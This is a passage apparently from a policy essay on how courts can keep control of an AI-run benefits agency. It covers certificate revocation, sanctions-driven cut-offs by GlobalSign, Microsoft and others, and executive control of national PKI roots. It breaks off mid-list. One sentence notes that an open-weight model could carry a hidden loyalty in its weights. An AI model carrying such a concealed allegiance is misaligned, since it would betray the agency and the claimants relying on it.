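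A live check gives a fresher answer than a published list, but it reveals to the server's operator which judge's certificate the agency is looking up, just as an order arrives. A captured operator could answer "revoked" once, let the order fail, and answer "good" from then on. A published list is the same for everyone, so a judge's clerk can check it each morning. If the agency prefers live checks, it should at least keep every signed answer, since two contradictory ones would expose the operator.

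Another option is to issue certificates that expire so soon that there is little need to revoke them. Since March 2026, a website certificate has counted as "short-lived" if it is valid for seven days or less. *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, a section of the Forum's rules, requires an authority to revoke an ordinary certificate within 24 hours if, for example, the holder asks in writing. Authorities can choose whether to offer revocation for short-lived certificates at all.

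Even then, the authority can still shut a judge out by declining to renew. Suppose a certificate lasts L days, the judge renews it when r days remain, and the issuer decides at some random moment to stop renewing. The judge then has between r and L days left, and on average:

(L + r) / 2

| Certificate lifetime | Renewed with | Shortest time left | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 30 days to go | 30 days | 115 days |
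| 47 days | 15 days to go | 15 days | 31 days |
| 7 days | 2 days to go | 2 days | 4.5 days |

If the issuer's only response to a stolen card is to stop renewing its certificate, the thief can use the card until the certificate expires, just as the judge could have. A lifetime short enough to stop thieves quickly therefore also makes judges' certificates expire quickly. With a revocation list, the authority can cut off one stolen key within hours and leave the other certificates valid for a year.

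The agency is therefore probably better off with certificates that last about a year and strict rules on revoking them. A revocation leaves a signed entry that the judge can dispute, but a refusal to renew leaves no such entry. The issuer's contract should require the same notice, written reasons and right of appeal for both, and the verifier should keep accepting the old certificate until the appeal is over.

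### When the verifier cannot get a recent list

A strict verifier rejects every order when it has no recent revocation data, while a lenient one accepts orders anyway. If the data are available 99.9% of the time, ordinary faults will make a strict verifier reject all orders for about nine hours a year. Anyone who can cut the connection can make this last longer.

The lenient verifier looks safe only if outages are random. Suppose one order in 1,000 arrives during an outage and one in 1,000 comes from a revoked key. If these events are independent, the chance that an order does both is one in a million. But a thief who can block the list chooses when it is missing, so they aren't independent.

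A grace period is better than either. The verifier could accept a revocation list up to three days old. A thief who blocked new lists could then use a revoked key for at most three more days. Someone trying to shut out the courts would have to block new lists for three days, while the agency's staff looked for another way to deliver one. They could easily find one, because a revocation list carries its own signature and can safely arrive by any route, such as on a memory stick brought by a court clerk. A live answer couldn't be delivered by hand because it expires within minutes.

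After three days, the verifier could treat orders according to the harm they might do, carrying out those that continue or restore a payment at its previous amount and holding those that stop one. A thief might restart payments to people who had lost their entitlement, and a genuine order to stop a fraud would have to wait. Both would cost money, but losing a payment could leave a disabled person unable to buy food.

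### Revocations in Russia

At 02:10 British time on 13 June 2026, GlobalSign began revoking certificates it had issued to Russian companies, according to a report published that day, *GlobalSign начал отзывать SSL-сертификаты у российских компаний* (Antipov, 2026). GlobalSign is a certificate authority founded in Belgium and owned by the Japanese group GMO. By morning T-Bank was texting customers that they might have trouble logging in to some Russian websites and apps. GlobalSign's Russian subsidiary told its partners that it couldn't influence the decision.

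Many foreign certificate authorities had stopped serving Russian and Belarusian websites in March 2022, leaving GlobalSign as the last big commercial one. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) covered about 165,000 .ru domains with valid certificates two days after the revocations began. GlobalSign had issued 13.4% of them, compared with about 1% worldwide. Let's Encrypt, a free American service, had issued about 74%, and Russia's state authority had issued certificates for 17 websites.

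Other estimates of GlobalSign's importance differ widely. Antipov reports that Russia's digital ministry put GlobalSign's share of Russian sites at no more than 5%, while the company Astra Cloud put it at about 90% of Western commercial certificates in the country. He also cites a worldwide share of 20.4% from the survey firm W3Techs, and if that is right, Russia did not depend on GlobalSign unusually heavily. The 17 websites matter more for anyone designing a scheme, because Russia had already built a substitute and hardly anyone was using it on the day they needed it.

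IPinfo also found that GlobalSign's Russian business had been shrinking for months, from a peak of about 30,000 .ru domains in October 2025 to about 22,000 in June. IPinfo suggests that some owners had moved or hadn't renewed before the announcement. Its counts can't separate customers who left from those GlobalSign turned away, which makes a refusal to renew hard to prove.

Early reports in June forecast that 15,000 to 20,000 domains were at risk. Within days GlobalSign added more than 300 domains belonging to 44 companies, including the oil company Rosneft and the bank Gazprombank, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’*. *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026), in the business daily Коммерсантъ, reported that by November foreign authorities had revoked 11,000 certificates held by 1,300 Russian organisations. That total is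 consistent with the June forecast, which counted domains, because one certificate can cover several domains.

Installing a new certificate didn't always solve the problem, because some mobile apps accept only one particular certificate or issuer. Antipov notes that the makers of these apps had to release a new version, which Russian companies could not always get into foreign app stores quickly. The benefits agency would face a similar delay if its verifier accepted only certificates on a list of known digests and made each new one wait three days. If an issuer revoked every judge's certificate on a Monday, the verifier would not accept new orders from any judge until Thursday. Each judge should therefore hold a spare certificate from the courts' second issuer, already on the list and past its waiting period.

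### The move to the state root

Some Russian organisations turned to HARICA, a Greek academic certificate authority, and then to TrustAsia in China. Seven major banks moved to certificates under the Russian state root, which no mainstream browser accepts, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*. The digital ministry told people to install the root or use Yandex Browser, which already includes it, and called this safe. Security researchers warned in 2022 and again in 2026 that whoever controls the root could use it to intercept traffic, as Kazakhstan had done with its own.

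The revocations may have strengthened the government that the sanctions were meant to weaken, because they gave bank customers who had relied on a foreign issuer a practical reason to install a root that the Russian state controls.

Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said in August that Russian banking systems and email had become "ideal targets for hacker attacks". It estimated that a large company might spend 10 to 50 million roubles and up to six months reconfiguring its systems. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, has an interest in making the damage sound severe. Cimpanu (2026), in *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia*, judged that companies and state bodies had mostly coped after short outages, and that the lasting trouble fell on ordinary people whose browsers don't accept the new certificates.

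GlobalSign gave more warning before its next planned round of revocations, telling the Russian domain registrar Ru-Center in early November. Ru-Center expected the round to affect dozens of organisations. Other authorities had begun revoking certificates outside Russia. On 20 November the Italian authority Actalis revoked certificates for almost 20 domains of Sberbank's Belarusian business, according to CNews' *У «дочек» российских компаний в СНГ массово отзывают SSL-сертификаты* (2026). CNews counted 220 revocations since the start of summer across the domains of eight neighbouring countries.

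Actalis gave its reason as "privilege withdrawn", one of a few standard codes. CNews says people usually connect the code with sanctions, but under the Forum's rules an authority also uses it when a customer reports that the original application was unauthorised. A judge who found this code beside their serial number couldn't tell whether a clerk had corrected a mistake or a government had objected to a ruling. The agency should require a written reason and the name of whoever made the decision.

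### Let's Encrypt and the sanctioned state

The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, rewrote its contract with users twice that summer. Version 1.7 of Let's Encrypt's *Subscriber Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, required every user to promise that they were not in a country under comprehensive US sanctions. A shopkeeper in Tehran would have broken the contract just by requesting a certificate, and a breach was grounds for revocation.

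Users objected, and Let's Encrypt apologised for wording that "gave an incomplete view of the relevant laws". It explained that US rules allow it to serve non-governmental people and organisations in several comprehensively sanctioned countries, and that it had always done so. It added that the new text "does not change where or to whom Let's Encrypt issues certificates". The permission doesn't cover governments, and Cimpanu reads the rules as prohibiting certificates for them.

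Version 1.8, dated 6 July, dropped the promise about location. But Let's Encrypt's revised *Subscriber Agreement* (2026) lets the organisation refuse new certificates or end the service "without prior notice" if it decides that sanctions bar a user, or whoever owns or controls the user. It does have to publish changes to the agreement at least 14 days before they take effect. A user who wants to sue must do so in San Jose, California, within a year.

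All the major providers refused Iran's state-run Fars news agency in July, according to Cimpanu, and Iranian banks switched to Chinese providers in September to keep their websites running.

Courts are part of the state as well. Suppose that foreign governments sanction the benefits agency's country because its cabinet has been persecuting the opposition. An issuer that may serve only non-governmental users would have to drop the judges along with the ministers. The judge who is trying to restrain the cabinet would lose a key because of the cabinet's own conduct. A domestic issuer would avoid this, but the cabinet can put pressure on a domestic issuer. This is a good argument for giving the courts one issuer of each kind and letting the verifier accept either. (Governments can cut off email and cloud services in the same way, and a second key issuer does nothing about those.)

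### Conflicting accounts of the cause

Antipov, IPinfo and Коммерсантъ attribute the Russian revocations to new CA/Browser Forum requirements on sanctions. TechRadar dates the requirements to 4 May 2026 and says they require checks against US and European sanctions lists. Cimpanu instead attributes the trouble in both countries to sanctions the US Treasury issued in May.

The Forum's documents don't support the first explanation. The revision table in CA/Browser Forum's *TBR SC104* (2026) lists no version of the website certificate rules that took effect on 4 May. The changes on either side of that date took effect on 31 March and 19 May. One made general corrections to formatting, definitions and the like, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC095v3* (2026), and the other concerned how authorities record their checks on who controls a domain. The provisions on approving applications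 in CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* contain no sanctions check. The closest match by date is a ballot to make the email certificate rules consistent with the website rules, which was due to leave its review period on 1 May according to CA/Browser Forum's *Final Minutes for CA/B Forum Plenary Meeting* (2026).

The Forum already had similar rules for some certificates. *Denied Lists and Other Legal Block Lists*, from its rules for code-signing certificates, requires an authority to check applicants for one type of certificate against any list of parties that its local law bars it from doing business with. The Forum's guidelines for extended-validation website certificates, which authorities issue after stricter identity checks, have long contained the same requirement. Both rules predate 2026, so neither can be the new requirement the press described, though they may have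 contributed to the confusion.

The Treasury explanation fits Iran better than Russia. In May, OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, added names to its list, including an energy company in the United Arab Emirates it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* announced a much larger package that exposed Iran's technology sector to sanctions, but it came in August, two months after GlobalSign had started revoking certificates. Neither measure would explain why a Russian oil company lost its certificates.

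The most likely explanation is that certificate authorities began to enforce sanctions law that already applied to them. Antipov notes that GlobalSign has to follow European sanctions and that it audited its existing certificates before revoking any. Let's Encrypt says it has always complied with US law. This explanation doesn't account for the timing, and GlobalSign may have had legal advice that it hasn't published.

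The confusion itself did harm, because a company that lost its certificate couldn't know whom to ask for a review. GlobalSign's local office had no say in the decision, and the Forum had apparently passed no new rule on sanctions. An issuer that revokes a judge's certificate should have to name the law or order it relies on, so that the judge can challenge it before whoever made it.

### Revocation for breaking a rule

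A certificate authority can cut off thousands of users without a political motive. In July 2026 CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, warned its members that HARICA would revoke a large batch of certificates on Saturday 25 July. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) explains that the batch included every server certificate issued through a shared academic service between 27 March and 20 July.

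HARICA had twice issued certificates that broke its own published policy. In one case, the certificates included a capability that HARICA had promised to leave out because Chrome was about to stop supporting it. The Forum's rules require an authority to revoke such certificates within five calendar days of discovering the breach. Some administrators who had replaced their certificates after the first violation had to replace them again within days.

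HARICA's users were better off than GlobalSign's. They had a date, a reason and a rule they could look up, and the rule covered everyone in the batch regardless of what HARICA thought of them. They could also get replacements from HARICA itself.

But a strict rule can be abused. A cabinet that controlled the courts' issuer could search the judges' certificates for a technical slip, such as a wrongly completed field, and then say the rules required it to revoke them all. The benefits agency should distinguish faults that would let somebody forge an order from faults that wouldn't. For harmless faults, the issuer should deliver working replacements before it revokes anything. Since December 2025 the Forum has also required website authorities to have a tested plan for mass revocation, and the courts' issuers should rehearse one with the judges.

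### Who may silence a court

An administrator can also cut off one court without revoking a certificate. The agency's list of accepted issuers records which names the courts' issuer may certify. If an administrator deletes the constitutional court from that entry, the AI stops accepting orders from any of its judges. It still accepts orders from the other courts, and nothing appears on any revocation list. If the issuer's own certificate sets the limit, whoever signed that certificate can replace it with a narrower one. The agency should apply the same rules to narrowing an issuer's range as to revoking a key.

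The simplest safeguard is to have the judge sign the revocation. A judge who retires or changes cards can sign with the key being revoked, and one who loses a card can sign with the spare. Let's Encrypt already treats any revocation request signed with the certificate's own key as valid. A thief could also send such a request, but it would only disable the stolen key, and the judge could switch to the spare. For a change that would affect a whole court, the verifier could require signatures from all the judges who would lose access, or from a large majority of them.

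An unconscious judge can't consent to having a key revoked, and a judge convicted of taking bribes may refuse. Somebody else must then be able to revoke the key, and the obvious precaution is to require the agreement of two independent bodies, such as the issuer and a judges' council. Suppose each has a 5% chance of capture. Requiring both reduces the chance of a malicious revocation from 5% to 0.25%. But if each answers an urgent call within an hour 80% of the time, both will do so only 64% of the time, so 36% of stolen keys would stay in use for more than an hour. These numbers are invented, but the conflict between speed and safety will arise with any realistic ones.

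The agency can avoid most of it by separating suspension from revocation. One body could suspend a key immediately, but the suspension would end automatically after, say, 72 hours unless the other body confirmed it. The internet's certificate standard already provides for a temporary hold. The verifier would have to refuse a second suspension of the same judge without the council's signature, because otherwise a captured issuer could start a new one every three days.

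| Reason | Who can act | When it takes effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports a stolen card | The judge | At once | The judge uses the spare |
| Issuer suspects theft and can't reach the judge | The issuer alone | Suspension at once | Ends after 72 hours unless the council confirms it |
| Judge leaves office against their will | The issuer and the council | After 14 days' notice | Appeal before it takes effect |
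| Harmless technical fault | The issuer | Once replacements work | Audit office checks the fault |
| Sanctions or another government's order | The issuer, if the law compels it | After as much notice as the law allows | The courts' other issuer keeps working |
| Court removed from an issuer's range | The courts and a body the cabinet doesn't appoint | After public notice | Appeal before it takes effect |

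The last safeguard for sanctions works only if no single order can reach both issuers, so they should be in different jurisdictions and have different owners.

The agency also has to decide what happens to orders that a judge signed before the key was revoked. Under the certificate standard, an authority can add to a revocation the date on which it thinks the key became unsafe, which can be earlier than the revocation. An earlier date makes sense after a theft, but a captured issuer could use one to cancel a month of rulings, including the one that restored the 30,000 payments. The verifier should record when each order arrives and let a revocation affect only orders that arrive after it, unless the judge or the council confirms the earlier date.

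Winning an appeal does little for a judge who has no key with which to order the agency to comply. The appeal body therefore needs its own key, from a different issuer, and the verifier must accept its order to lift a suspension without the original issuer's cooperation. A captured appeal body could use this power to bring back a stolen key, so it should be able to restore only keys that the judge has confirmed, in person, are still in the judge's possession.

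## Preparing for a foreign supplier's cut-off

An appeal body can restore a judge's key, but the judge also needs a program to sign with and a running AI to receive the order. At the benefits agency, a judge might log in to the signing program through an American software company, while the verifier and the AI run on the foreign host's servers. Either supplier can stop the order even if every certificate remains valid. Losing the login service may do the most damage, because it also locks staff out of other programs that are still running.

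### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. On 6 February 2025, a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump imposed sanctions over its work. His order, identified as Executive Order 14203 in OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025), barred American companies from providing services to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

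In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email (PBS, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, 2025). Court staff told the agency that Microsoft had cancelled the address and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider, according to an extract that De Martin (2025) posted to a mailing list.

Microsoft accepts that Khan was disconnected after the sanctions, but who disconnected him is disputed. Nobody claims that Microsoft cut off the rest of the court in 2025. The company told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and added: "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." Its president, Brad Smith, had given journalists the same assurance in June 2025, as heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports.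 Both statements are about the court as a customer, and Microsoft did not say in either who closed Khan's account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) wrote in the *New York Times* that Microsoft suspended the account, and that the company described this as a decision made in consultation with the court.

In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further, telling British MPs that ending Khan's service was the court's decision, not Microsoft's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When an MP replied that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward said "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The correction appears to withdraw the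 claim that the court decided.

Either version should worry the benefits agency. If Microsoft closed the account, a supplier can cut off a single official. If the court closed it, it probably did so because it feared losing the service for everyone else. That would mean a supplier's government can get an institution to disconnect its own staff. A judge should therefore be able to sign an order without logging in to an account run by an outside company.

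### From one official to the whole court

The United States sanctioned four judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in June 2025. By November the ICC was planning to replace Microsoft's office software on about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). The replacement, openDesk, comes from a company owned by the German federal government, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. Its code is open source, so anyone may copy and change it, and a customer can keep running it if the supplier leaves.

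The court still needed people to maintain such software. In May 2026 the ICC's *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* invited companies to offer support for two versions of Linux and for a database. By September, according to CNews, the court had decided to stop using every system owned by a company under American jurisdiction.

On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Lee and Quell (2026) report in *‘Piece by piece’* that American companies, including technology firms, have six months to end their business with the court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate against us". Three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions against them personally, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

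Reports conflict on whether and when Microsoft's services ended. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) said on 24 September, two weeks before the court itself was sanctioned, that Microsoft had stopped working with it. In November, Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) attributed the loss of Microsoft's services to the October sanctions.

Moving to European suppliers has not solved the problem either. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, dropped its ICC contracts for fear of American sanctions, CNews reported on 21 September. A Dutch company may need American software, customers or banks, so Washington can influence it even though it is not American. The European Union could respond with its "blocking statute", which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called this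 the "nuclear option". The statute would force a company like ProcoliX to break either European law or American sanctions, and some companies might choose to break European law.

### A refinery that sued

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to the company. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was also blocking access to Nayara's own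 data, despite fully paid licences.

Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It alleged breach of contract and sought help from the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued a notice and before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The judges never had to decide whether Microsoft could lawfully obey European sanctions in India, although Nayara announced that the court had closed the case in its favour. The court let Nayara return if the problem recurred, and Microsoft was still discussing the matter with the EU, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

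Nayara also had to cut back refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of software. A refinery can run for a few days without email, but the benefits agency's AI needs servers to make any payments.

The lawsuit worked quickly because Microsoft has a large business in India and the sanctions came from neither its home government nor India's. A host under orders from its own government would have much more to lose by obeying a foreign court.

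### Who may own the Dutch login system

Dutch citizens use DigiD to log in to government services. The company Solvinity manages DigiD's infrastructure and much of the communication within the justice system, according to Techzine's *Kyndryl abandons Solvinity acquisition, but case not yet closed*. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity.

Opponents raised two risks, one to confidentiality and one to continuity. The bureau that screens investments advised that US authorities might use American law to get sensitive information through Kyndryl, as Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition* explains. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, pointed out that if the United States ever imposed sanctions on the Netherlands, Kyndryl might have to stop work there and citizens would lose DigiD. Demands for data are much more common than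 sanctions on an ally, but a shutdown would affect everyone at once. Kyndryl told parliament that the data were safe, but could promise only to do its best, according to Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026).

The competition authority, ACM, had found no competition problem, but on 26 May 2026 the government blocked the €100 million deal, the first American takeover the bureau had stopped since its creation in 2020, as van den Berg and Sterling reported for Reuters. In July a Rotterdam judge declined to suspend the ban. The judge found only that Solvinity could await the government's review without irreversible harm, according to Hart van Nederland's *Rechtbank laat verbod op overname DigiD-beheerder in stand* (2026). Nieuws.nl goes further and describes the ruling as confirming the ban.

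State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts reached the same conclusion again in October, in a letter reproduced as 1848.nl's *Afronding bezwaarprocedure voorgenomen overname van Solvinity* (2026). Kyndryl has given up, but on 3 December Aerdts told parliament that the company behind Solvinity had appealed. The majority shareholder is Host Lux, whose name includes the Luxembourg form of a limited company. Hart van Nederland also carried a report that the Dutch state had a chance to buy Solvinity and declined. The ban therefore blocks one buyer but leaves DigiD's infrastructure with an owner that wants to sell.

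The benefits agency could write its own version of this power into the hosting contract. If the host changed hands, the agency would have the right to leave with its data and to receive continued service for a fixed period.

### ICANN's answer to Ukraine

ICANN is the non-profit whose staff guard the domain name system's root key. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked it to cut off Russia. He wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru, help revoke certificates for websites under those domains, and shut down the system's root servers in Russia.

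ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. Marby gave several reasons:

- ICANN's job is to keep the internet working, and it has no authority to impose sanctions.
- Its agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative.
- Taking sides would damage trust in the system that coordinates internet names worldwide.
- People need broad access to the internet to get reliable information and a range of views.
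- ICANN does not control website certificates, and independent organisations run the root servers.

One drawback of the refusal was that Russian state websites kept their names along with everyone else's. But removing .ru, even for a good reason, would have shown every government that it could ask the coordinator to remove others. The coordinator was neutral partly because it lacked the power to carry out the whole request.

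Ukraine could only make a request of ICANN. Because ICANN is incorporated in California, an American court or sanctions order would be a much harder test of its neutrality. Microsoft's position over Khan was closer to facing such an order. The benefits agency should therefore give little weight to a host's promise of neutrality unless it knows which governments can override it.

### What each precaution costs and leaves exposed

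| Precaution | Main cost | Helps against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local servers with a foreign owner | Low for the agency, since the host builds them | Broken links abroad | An order to the owner to stop |
| Keys held by the agency | Modest, but losing a key can mean losing data | A host that reads stored files | A host that switches off |
| Second supplier | Up to double the running cost | One company's failure or refusal | A government with power over both |
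| Open-weight model run at home | High: chips, a building and specialist staff | Withdrawal by the developer or host | Spare parts, new versions and whoever runs the building |
| Rehearsed offline operation | Staff time and some spare equipment | Any cut-off, for a limited time | Decisions that need fresh information |

Milward assured the MPs that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels", but their owner can still turn off the service. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, as Fortune reported, and it serves Europe through companies based there, according to The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans*. A lawsuit might succeed eventually, but claimants need their money within weeks. Milward's better argument was that technology is one of America's greatest exports and cutting off allies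 would ruin the trade. That probably protects a large ally fairly well, though it did not protect the ICC.

If the agency holds its own encryption keys, the host can't read its stored files. But the keys can't recover those files if the only copy is on the host's servers. The data are also normally decrypted while the AI works, because it has to read a claim to decide it. The agency should keep a current copy of its files off the host's servers, together with the verifier and its trust anchors.

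A second supplier helps only if the same government can't stop both. ProcoliX suggests asking each candidate about its banks, software and largest customers as well as its owners.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can't recall a copy that is already on the agency's machines. But the agency would still need someone to supply chips and improvements, and any hidden loyalty in the weights would also be in the agency's copy.

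How much of this the agency needs depends on how long a replacement takes. If it gets N days' notice and needs M days to move, the service is down for:

max(0, M − N) days

OFAC allowed 33 days to wind down dealings with the people it sanctioned in June 2025. It sanctioned the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, on 18 August 2026, and its *General License No. 12* (2026) allowed 30 days to wind down dealings with her. If an agency that relies on a foreign supplier needs 180 days to build a replacement, 30 days' notice leaves it without a service for 150 days. A standby that staff can start in three days would prevent that gap, and a cut-off without warning would interrupt the service for only three days.

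The simplest standby is a copy of the last approved payment list, which needs no AI. The agency saves the list each month on its own machine, and in an emergency it pays everyone the same amount again. The list slowly becomes wrong as people die, recover or move. If 1% of cases change each month, the share still right after m months is 0.99ᵐ. That is 97% after three months and 94% after six, when about 1,750 of 30,000 payments would be wrong. The 1% is invented, but even at a much higher rate, paying from the old list would usually do less harm than paying nobody. New claimants would have to wait or go to a caseworker.

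Microsoft also sells a service, Azure Local, that can run some types of work disconnected for a time, according to Milward. The agency should find out how long, and what happens when a licence needs renewing. It could learn both by unplugging its outside connections for a weekend each year. The test would also expose unlisted dependencies, such as a login check abroad or a bank that won't accept a payment file by another route. The bank matters because sanctions can also restrict finance, as the October measures did when they cut the ICC off from American financial services and the dollar.

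### When an outsider should be able to refuse

A foreign supplier can also deny tools to a government that abuses them. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry (Microsoft, 2025). *The Guardian* had reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians, and Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of that account. A company owned by the Israeli state would have been much less likely to disable the services.

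Microsoft did not look at the ministry's data for the review. It used its own business records, which showed how much storage and which AI services the ministry was using. A host with similar access to the benefits agency might notice an enormous new surveillance archive, but an unlawful order stopping 30,000 payments would look like the agency's normal activity.

Running the whole system domestically can strengthen a domestic group that seizes control of it. A cabinet that owns the servers, employs the technicians and has its own copy of the model no longer needs foreign cooperation. It could ignore the courts and call any outside objection an attack on national sovereignty. Cut-offs can also come from a country's own government, as when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

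But the agency can't choose whom a foreign power will punish. In 2025 Microsoft's services became unavailable to a war crimes prosecutor, an Indian refinery and units of a defence ministry. The company acted on evidence of misuse by the customer only in the case of the ministry units. Sanctions on an abusive cabinet would also stop the AI for innocent disabled people, just as they can cause judges to lose their certificates.

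The agency can keep some of the benefit by dividing the work. It could run existing payments on a small domestic system that accepts court orders to continue or restore a payment at its previous amount. The foreign host would run the AI that reassesses claims and applies new rules. If the host withdrew, people already receiving benefits would still be paid, but a cabinet that wanted to search thousands of files for reasons to reject its opponents would lose its easiest way to do so. The domestic system would need an administrator whom the cabinet can't dismiss, because otherwise the cabinet could switch it off.

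## Keeping courts and legislatures independent of the executive's keys

The courts still depend on the cabinet if its officials manage the keys that the state issues to judges, even if the benefits agency moves its payments to domestic servers. In the United States and Brazil, executive bodies manage the root keys behind government certificates.

### The American federal root

The US government has a network of certificate authorities called the Federal Public Key Infrastructure. A Management Authority operates the federal government's common root and a "bridge" that links it to other authorities, according to *Federal Public Key Infrastructure (FPKI)* from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages shared services for federal agencies.

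A separate Policy Authority makes the rules. The council of federal chief information officers created it in 2002, according to the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *Federal Public Key Infrastructure Policy Authority Charter* (2021). According to GSA, each agency's chief information officer appoints members, and the group oversees issuing and revoking the certificates that connect one authority to another. GSA also co-chairs the group and grants authority to operate to the companies that issue certificates to federal staff.

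Judges who used certificates under this root could lose them if the issuing company revoked them, GSA withdrew the company's authority to operate, or the Management Authority revoked the company's own certificate. These powers exist on paper, which is not evidence that anyone has used them against a court.

The root also has no effect on a computer until somebody installs it. When the government replaced the root in 2020 and 2021, GSA told agencies to distribute the new one to their own workstations and servers. A court that manages its own computers can therefore choose which roots those computers accept. But this doesn't help a judge whose order goes to the benefits agency, because the agency's administrator chooses the trust anchors in the verifier.

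### Who controls a court's internet name

The cybersecurity agency CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the registry of internet names that end in .gov. It does so under a law that the president signed in December 2020, according to *Requirements for the registration and use of .gov domains*.

Congress and the courts authorise their own requests for .gov names. Under *Eligibility for .gov domains*, the chief information officer of the House of Representatives must authorise the House's requests, and the courts' Administrative Office must authorise those of every federal court except the Supreme Court, whose technology director authorises its requests. According to *Gov for executive branch federal agencies*, the White House budget office reviews only executive agencies' requests. Congress and the courts also run some systems themselves. The Administrative Office runs the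 federal courts' electronic filing system, and the Government Publishing Office, part of the legislative branch, digitally signs the bills and laws it publishes online.

Running the registry gives much more power than choosing who may request a name. If CISA removed a court's name, the court's website and email would stop working. If it pointed the name at another server, whoever ran that server could get a valid website certificate for the name and read messages meant for the court. The benefits agency's country should therefore not send judges' renewal notices or warnings about unfamiliar certificates only to an email address that a cabinet body can redirect.

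### A court issuer under Brazil's single root

Brazil chose a single national root run by the government. Its operator, the National Institute of Information Technology (ITI), is under the Ministry of Management, according to ITI's *Carta de Serviço ao Usuário* (2025). In 2018 ITI was under the Casa Civil, the office that coordinates the president's government, and older descriptions of it as part of the presidency are out of date.

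The presidency has kept more influence over the rules. The 2001 measure that created the system attached its policy committee to the Casa Civil. The president appoints the committee's five civil society members, and ministries and other executive bodies name the rest. A membership chart from the national system, ICP-Brasil (2022), lists a Casa Civil official as the committee's coordinator.

Brazil's judiciary has its own certificate authority within this system, AC-JUS, which publishes its rules in its *Declaração de Práticas de Certificação* (2023). This probably protects individual judges fairly well, because a government that wanted to use the root to silence one judge would have to revoke AC-JUS's own certificate, which would be obvious and would disrupt courts across the country.

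It does much less to stop the executive from impersonating judges, because whoever controls the single root can still certify a second issuer in the courts' name.

### Poland's software for assigning judges

Control of a state's software can affect judges even if nobody uses a key. In 2018 Poland's justice ministry introduced SLPS, a program that assigns cases to judges at random. A 2017 law requires random assignment, which is supposed to stop anyone from steering a case to a friendly judge. But the ministry, which is part of the executive, developed the program and sets its rules by regulation.

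The Eticas Foundation recounts that watchdog groups complained that nobody could verify that the draws were random, because the ministry described the algorithm but withheld the source code. In March 2025 a deputy justice minister, Mazur (2025), told an MP with similar doubts that the algorithm was public and that anyone could look up the report of a draw by its case number. The MP had asked about a draw in which only one judge supposedly took part. The Warsaw court had denied this within three days, and Mazur suggested that people had misread a second report, on the draw for lay judges.

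The ministry's published description, Polish Ministry of Justice's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), is 44 pages long. It tells outsiders how the program should work, but they would need the source code, and a way to match it to the running copy, to confirm that the program works that way. The reports of individual draws can reveal a pattern if someone cheats often enough. In a court with 20 judges, an honest draw gives a case to a particular judge one time in 20. The chance that this judge gets five sensitive cases in a row is:

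(1/20)⁵ = 1 in 3.2 million

Five such results would be strong evidence of cheating, but one would prove nothing, and a government may need to influence only one case.

In November 2025 a second letter from Mazur (2025) listed nine faults found since December 2023. Three of them matter to anyone designing a similar system:

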